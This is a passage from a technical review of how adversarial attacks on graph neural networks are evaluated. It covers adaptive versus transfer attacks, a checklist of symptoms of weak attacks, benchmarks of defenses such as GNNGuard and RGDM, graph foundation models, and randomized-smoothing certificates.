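|---|---|---|
| GPPT, an existing method | 20.3% to 32.1% | 33.0% to 46.9% |
| Extra prompts for suspicious nodes | 45.6% to 54.6% | 53.4% to 57.3% |

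Tuning on guessed labels did better still, with accuracies between 63.2% and 66.2% across both datasets. The improvement over GPPT is large, but three things weaken the test. It leaves out RGCN and ProGNN, the two models whose poisoning graphs transferred best. The GNN also learned its weights from clean graphs, so the perturbations could corrupt only the prompt, the final classifier and the graph used for prediction. Finally, the perturbations were made for models with about 248 labeled papers on Cora ML, whereas the models in this test had 35.

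The Citeseer results suggest that the perturbations had lost much of their effect. With guessed labels, accuracy was 59.7% on the clean graph and higher on the perturbed graphs from all four sources. Either accuracy with so few labels varies by several points from run to run, or the perturbations did not harm this method.

The paper describes these experiments as adaptive attacks, but the attacks were adapted to four other defenses, so against the new prompts they are transfer attacks. An attack adapted to the prompts would have to include the prompt tuning in its search, and could choose links that keep a node from looking suspicious.

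## Telling a strong adaptive evaluation from a weak one

*GPromptShield* called its experiments adaptive although none of the attacks targeted its own defense, so a reviewer can't rely on the label alone. But a reviewer can find most signs of a weak attack in the reported results or with a short experiment.

### Symptoms of a failing attack

| Symptom | Likely fault | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
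| Most candidate edges have a gradient of exactly zero | A filter, threshold or ranking blocks the gradient | The share of zeros on an undefended GCN, and the actual effect of flipping some of these edges |
| Brute force, random flips or a transfer attack does more damage than the gradient attack | The gradients mislead the search, or it stalls | New starting points, including the transferred perturbation |
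| Accuracy stays level or rises as the budget grows | The search stalls | A run with enough budget to cut all of a target's links |
| The result changes a lot with the random seed | The attack fits one trained model too closely | A search over several trained models, tested on new seeds |
| The final accuracy comes from an altered defense | A smooth replacement or missing filter remained in the test | The accuracy of the original code on the finished graph |

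None of these symptoms is conclusive. A zero gradient correctly indicates that flipping an edge has no effect on Jaccard-GCN, but it can be misleading for GNNGuard. The reviewer should therefore ask what happens when a few hundred zero-gradient edges are flipped, both on the clean graph and on a partly attacked one.

In the 2022 study, brute force often beat gradient attacks on single targets, so it is normal for a gradient attack to do slightly worse there. A direct search that does worse than a transferred perturbation is harder to excuse, because the search could have started from that perturbation.

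Accuracy that rises with the budget is a similar failure of the search, because a more damaging graph found at a smaller budget is still allowed at a larger one. Level accuracy is ambiguous, as it was for RUNG, but for local attacks it can be compared with the model's accuracy on isolated targets, which can be measured without a search. A budget equal to the target's degree is enough to delete all its links, so accuracy at that budget should be no higher than this baseline.

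Seeds matter most for poisoning because the attacker usually can't choose the seed the defender will train with, so the average over new seeds is the right number to report.

Testing an altered version of a defense can overestimate or underestimate its robustness, since the alteration may make the model harder or easier to fool. Kumar and Mishra avoided this problem in their attacks on graph foundation models. When a step in a model blocked the gradient, they used a differentiable substitute to search for attacks, then recomputed every result on the real model.

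### Planting a perturbation that the attack should find

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann et al., 2022) proposes a more direct test. It slightly modifies a neural network so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example, meaning a slightly changed version that the network misclassifies. If an attack fails on the modified network, its failure on the original network is poor evidence of robustness.

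They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published image defenses, and eleven of those evaluations failed. The stronger attacks that had broken these defenses passed, whereas a test that was simply too hard would have rejected them too.

The 2022 collection of perturbed graphs tests defenses, whereas this method tests attacks. It should carry over to graphs, and a version for local evasion attacks could work as follows:

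1. Train the defended model, fix its parameters and choose a target it classifies correctly.
2. Draw 100 random sets of flips within the budget, run the complete defense on each modified graph and record the target's margin.
3. Keep the set that gives the lowest margin, provided it is below the clean margin.
4. Subtract a constant from the target's true-class score, so that the margin stays positive on the clean graph but becomes slightly negative on the planted one.
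5. Run the attack on this modified model without revealing the planted flips.

If the margin is 2.0 on the clean graph and the lowest of the 100 margins is 1.6, subtracting 1.61 from the true-class score lowers them to 0.39 and −0.01. If the gradient attack then finds no perturbation that causes a misclassification, it has missed one that 100 random draws found.

Adding a constant to the logit margin doesn't change its gradient, so any filter or threshold that obstructed the search before still obstructs it. This makes shifting the score better than programming the model to change its answer whenever two particular papers are linked. Even a good gradient attack would miss such a trigger, because no gradient would lead to it. The reviewer can make the test harder by planting the result of a brute-force search instead of a random set.

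For a global attack, the reviewer would plant one set of flips and shift the scores of all the test nodes whose margins it lowers. The attack then has to reduce accuracy at least as much as the planted flips do. This is harder for poisoning because the margins depend on the training run, so the guarantee covers only the seed and settings used for planting.

Passing the test is a minimum requirement, because an attack that can match the best of 100 random draws may still fall far short of the worst graph in Φ(*A*).

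### A benchmark that ranks GNNGuard first

Ngo and colleagues rank GNNGuard as the most effective defense on homophilous graphs, where linked nodes tend to share a class. Averaged over three citation graphs and seven attacks, one flip made GNNGuard misclassify 5.0% of targets under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning. With five flips, the average for both settings was 17.6%.

The benchmark was designed more carefully than many earlier evaluations. About 354,500 of its 453,461 experiments were used to choose model settings, a choice that changed the attacks' success rates by 5.2 percentage points on average. Among the nodes the model classifies correctly, the ten with the most links and the ten with the fewest are included in each run's 50 targets. Choosing some targets by their number of links lowered the success rates by 9.8 points on average, because well-connected nodes are harder to attack.

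But nearly all the attacks searched for flips on an undefended surrogate. The table shows the percentage of targets that each model misclassified after one flip under evasion. It compares random flips with the strongest of the six attacks that use a surrogate.

| Model and attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, random flip | 13.2 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| GCN, strongest surrogate attack | 32.1 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
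| GNNGuard, random flip | 5.1 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| GNNGuard, strongest surrogate attack | 8.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

On the GCN, the best surrogate attack was at least twice as successful as random flips. On GNNGuard, random flips did better than all six surrogate attacks on Citeseer and PubMed. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the surrogate attacks clearly lost most of their advantage. Ngo and colleagues found that their simple baseline, which chooses links partly at random, also did well against several defenses, and they question how much the more complex attacks have achieved. For GNNGuard, a more likely explanation is that the surrogate favors links between dissimilar papers, and GNNGuard cuts those links.

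A low misclassification rate can be misleading without context. In one extreme case, GNNGuard misclassified none of the targets at any budget on Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages where linked pages mostly belong to different classes, but it had removed every link in the graph. The benchmark attacks only nodes that the model already classifies correctly, so this rate doesn't reflect any accuracy GNNGuard lost by discarding the links.

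#### Why adaptation made so little difference

Ngo and colleagues also ran PRBCD directly on two defended models, RGCN and ElasticGNN, and describe the difference from the fixed-surrogate version as marginal. ElasticGNN smooths the descriptions of linked nodes but allows large differences across some links. The table gives the percentage of misclassified targets on Cora under evasion.

| Flips | RGCN, fixed surrogate | RGCN, adaptive | ElasticGNN, fixed surrogate | ElasticGNN, adaptive |
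|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.4 | 27.7 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| 2 | 58.0 | 49.3 | 32.0 | 30.7 |
| 3 | 62.0 | 56.1 | 41.6 | 37.9 |
| 4 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| 5 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 50.4 | 50.1 |

The caption of the original table for the citation graphs swaps the two labels, but the main text and the table for the other graphs match the reading above. Under either reading, the 8.7-point gap on RGCN with two flips is larger than the standard deviation of either result.

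The differences elsewhere may be small because these defenses add little that an attack must adapt to. RGCN was about as robust as a GCN in the 2022 study, so perturbations found on a GCN should already work well against it.

This can't explain why the adaptive attack on RGCN did worse at every budget on Cora. There, the direct search missed flips that could be found with the surrogate, which is one of the symptoms in the checklist. RGCN's random sampling may have made the gradients noisy, or the search may have needed different settings. Starting the search from the surrogate's perturbation would have been an easy remedy. The same problem may also have affected the results on Squirrel, another Wikipedia network, where the adaptive attack on RGCN succeeded against 46.4% of targets with two flips and only 47.7% with five.

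The comparison also leaves out GNNGuard. Its cutoff blocks gradients, and its apparent advantage over the GCN disappeared under adaptive attacks in 2022. Results for RGCN and ElasticGNN are weak evidence of how GNNGuard would perform against an adaptive attack. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that GNNGuard resists perturbations made for other models, but not the claim that it is the most robust of the defenses tested.

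### RGDM: following the gradient part of the way

*RGDM* reports a much more serious attempt to attack its own defense. The defense uses a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to add labeled synthetic nodes and their links to the graph. The adaptive tests used SG-GSR, a GNN with defenses of its own, as the model trained on the enlarged graph, so the relevant comparison is SG-GSR with and without the synthetic nodes.

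The attacker knows the whole system and may flip links to both synthetic and original nodes. One version of the attack modifies only the finished training graph. The other also uses a straight-through estimator to differentiate through the mask that the generator uses to select trustworthy links. Both have a budget of 25% of the number of original links.

The table shows accuracy in percent under ordinary Metattack and under the version that differentiates through the mask.

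| Model and attack | Cora | Citeseer | Political blogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG-GSR, ordinary | 77.8 | 72.7 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| SG-GSR with RGDM, ordinary | 79.1 | 75.3 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| SG-GSR, through the mask | 74.5 | 69.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| SG-GSR with RGDM, through the mask | 76.9 | 72.4 | 86.6 | 86.3 |

RGDM's gain was 2.3 to 3.9 points when the attack modified only the finished graph. It fell to 1.7 to 3.2 points under the stronger attack, which included the mask in the gradient. The drop was 0.6 or 0.7 points on every dataset, which suggests that an attack that accounted for more of the generator might reduce the gain further.

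RGDM's gains over plain SG-GSR were larger under the adaptive attacks than under ordinary Metattack, where they were only 1.0 to 2.6 points. This is odd, because an attack designed for a defense should normally shrink the defense's advantage. The adaptive attacks lowered SG-GSR's accuracy by another 2.6 to 3.5 points, compared with 2.2 to 2.9 for RGDM. The synthetic nodes may provide real protection, or SG-GSR may just be easier to attack well because it is simpler.

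The baseline, plain SG-GSR, has no generator and so lacks RGDM's mask, but its accuracy also differed between the two attacks, by exactly 0.3 points on all four datasets. A reviewer should ask how each attack worked on the baseline.

The paper also reports only mean accuracies for the stronger attack, the one through the mask. For the attack on the finished graph, it includes standard deviations and p-values, with every p-value below 0.05. On PubMed, the gain was 1.7 points, which is smaller than the standard deviations of 2.4 and 2.7 points for accuracies in the weaker test.

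A larger gap lies between the mask and the synthetic nodes. In an ordinary poisoning attack, the attacker changes the original graph before the generator trains on it, so the flips could cause the generator to produce harmful nodes. An attack on the finished graph can change links that an outsider couldn't, but it doesn't test this possibility. A complete attack would follow the effect of each flip through the generator's training and through the many random steps the diffusion model takes to produce a node.

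Researchers would understandably stop short of this because it takes so much computation. Training the part of the generator that encodes the graph takes 153 minutes on PubMed. An attack on 25% of the links needs about 11,000 flips, so retraining that part once per flip would take more than three years on a single processor. A faster check, which needs no gradient through the generator, would be to collect a few dozen strong perturbations from different attacks, run the whole defense on each and report the lowest accuracy.

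### Defenses for graph foundation models

Kumar and Mishra studied graph foundation models, which researchers pretrain once and then apply to many kinds of graphs. These models convert every graph into a shared representation, such as singular vectors or text embeddings, and a decoder makes predictions from it. Kumar and Mishra attacked six public models after training and tested four ways of making the shared representation more robust.

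The table covers three of these methods. Attack success is the share of the model's accuracy that the attack removes.

| Defense and model | Success without defense | Success against defense, unaware attacker | Success against defense, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardization, GraphAny | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Smoothing with noise, GraphAny | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Smoothing with noise, GFT | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
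| Low-rank approximation, OpenGraph | 0.15 | 0.06 | not tested |

Standardization, which rescales the representation, appeared to stop most of the attack until the attacker included the rescaling in the gradient. The attacker recovered about two-thirds of the effect that the attack lost to smoothing on GraphAny by averaging over the noise, so smoothing kept a small benefit. GFT assigns each node to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and the added noise changed some of these assignments by itself.

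The low-rank defense failed because it lowered OpenGraph's clean accuracy from 0.61 to 0.42, which makes it unusable even if it resists adaptive attacks. The remaining defense stopped a change to a single codebook entry from altering the prediction, but the attacker switched to another part of the decoder and did more damage than on the undefended model.

Detecting attacked inputs worked better than resisting them. The detector learns what clean representations look like and flags unusual ones. Kumar and Mishra measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it scores an attacked input higher than a clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

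| Model | AUC, unaware attacker | AUC, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| GFT | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| ZeroG | 0.66 | 0.92 |

The attacker who knew about the detector added a penalty for unusual representations to the attack loss. On GraphAny, this made the attack harder to detect but cut its success from 0.37 to 0.12. This is good evidence that the detector at least forces attackers to give up some success to avoid detection.

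The ZeroG result is suspicious because an attack designed to avoid the detector became easier to detect. The attacker could have used the original attack and kept the AUC at 0.66. The penalty apparently misdirected the search, and the same approach produced the results for the other two models. Before relying on those results, a reviewer should ask for tests with more penalty weights and starting points. The failures of the other defenses need less scrutiny, since even a crude attack shows that a defense can be broken if it succeeds.

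OpenGraph shows several symptoms from the checklist. PGD did no better than noise because the model's code detaches the singular vectors from the gradient computation. Kumar and Mishra built an attack from the first-order formula for eigenvectors, which achieved a success of 0.15 with 10% of the edges, about five times that of random flips. However, perturbations that Metattack and PGD had found on an ordinary GCN did more damage than this attack on all three citation graphs. Kumar and Mishra report this and attribute OpenGraph's remaining resistance to nearly equal singular values, not to robustness.

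### Is an all-knowing attacker realistic?

Ngo and colleagues call white-box access a strong and often unrealistic assumption. A bank that uses a GNN to find fraudulent accounts would not publish the model's parameters, and most fraudsters would use whatever attack tools they could download. On this view, judging a defense by its worst case could lead the bank to reject one that would stop most real attacks.

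Non-adaptive tests can support a claim that a defense stops current attack tools, but not a claim that the model is robust. Not knowing the defense also limits an attacker less than it seems to. The attacker in the benchmark has the training data and labels, which are enough to train a surrogate GCN or a copy of GNNGuard, whose code is public. An attacker who doesn't know which defense the target uses could train several and look for flips that work on all of them, and the benchmark's results depend on the attacker not trying this.

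Kumar and Mishra provide some evidence that secrecy offers limited protection. On models that work with text embeddings, an attack with access only to the output scores achieved most of the effect of a white-box attack, using a few hundred queries per node. It edited text rather than links, so edge flips may require a different number of queries.

White-box results are a limited guide to practice because they don't show how much work an attack takes. A defense may still be worth having if all it does is make an attack take three days instead of three minutes. The best evaluations also include results for attackers with less access, and specify which attacker each result assumes.

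### Bracketing the truth with certificates

A certificate proves that no permitted change alters a prediction, so a certificate and an attack together bracket the true robustness:

$$\text{certified accuracy}(\Delta) \;\le\; R(\Delta) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the best attack}(\Delta)$$

Suppose an attack leaves 1,400 of 1,988 test papers correctly classified, and a certificate proves that 900 will stay correct under any attack within the budget. The number that would stay correct under the strongest such attack is then between 900 and 1,400. Better attacks or better proofs can narrow this range. If an attack leaves fewer than 900 correct, at least one of the results is wrong, or they concern different models or budgets.

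Randomized smoothing is a common way to obtain certificates. It creates many noisy copies of the graph, flipping the link between each pair of nodes with probability β, and returns the class the model predicts most often across the copies. Let *p* be the share of noisy copies of the clean graph for which the model predicts the true class, and suppose the attacker flips one link.

Some noisy copies agree with the clean graph about that link, and others don't. Let $q_1$ be the share of votes for the true class among the copies that agree, and $q_2$ the share among the others. Before and after the attack, the total shares are

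$$p = (1-\beta)\,q_1 + \beta\,q_2, \qquad p' = \beta\,q_1 + (1-\beta)\,q_2$$

The proportions swap because, after the attack, a copy agrees with the clean graph only if the noise happens to undo the flip. When β is below one half, the worst case for the defender is $q_1 = 1$. Solving the first equation for $q_2$ and substituting gives, for *p* of at least 1 − β,

$$p' \ge \beta + \frac{(1-\beta)(p - 1 + \beta)}{\beta}$$

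If the right side is above one half, no single flip can change the winning class. The result holds for every model, whether or not an attacker can get a gradient.

The amount of noise makes certification difficult. If each node pair is flipped with probability β = 0.01, the true class needs about 99.5% of the votes for the prediction to be certified against even one flip. On Cora ML, this noise adds about 31,000 false links to a graph with 5,069 real ones, and few models would be that consistent on such graphs. Versions for sparse graphs add links with a much lower probability than they delete them. This keeps the graph usable but weakens the guarantee against added links, which make up most of the changes in real attacks.

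A certificate also has to cover the same model and the same changes as the attack it is compared with. Smoothing certifies the vote over noisy copies of the input, so the attack that supplies the upper bound has to target that vote. In the study of graph foundation models, the certificate covered only changes to the internal representation, and the certified distance was smaller than the attack budget, so it gave no lower bound for the attacks in the experiment. For GFT, Kumar and Mishra could not translate the certificate into a guarantee about inputs, because an arbitrarily small change can move a node to a different codebook entry.

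Ngo and colleagues left certificates out of their benchmark because most of the defenses they tested have no compatible code for computing them. For those defenses, the lower bound on robustness is unknown, so the robustness estimate depends entirely on how hard someone has tried to lower the upper bound with stronger attacks.
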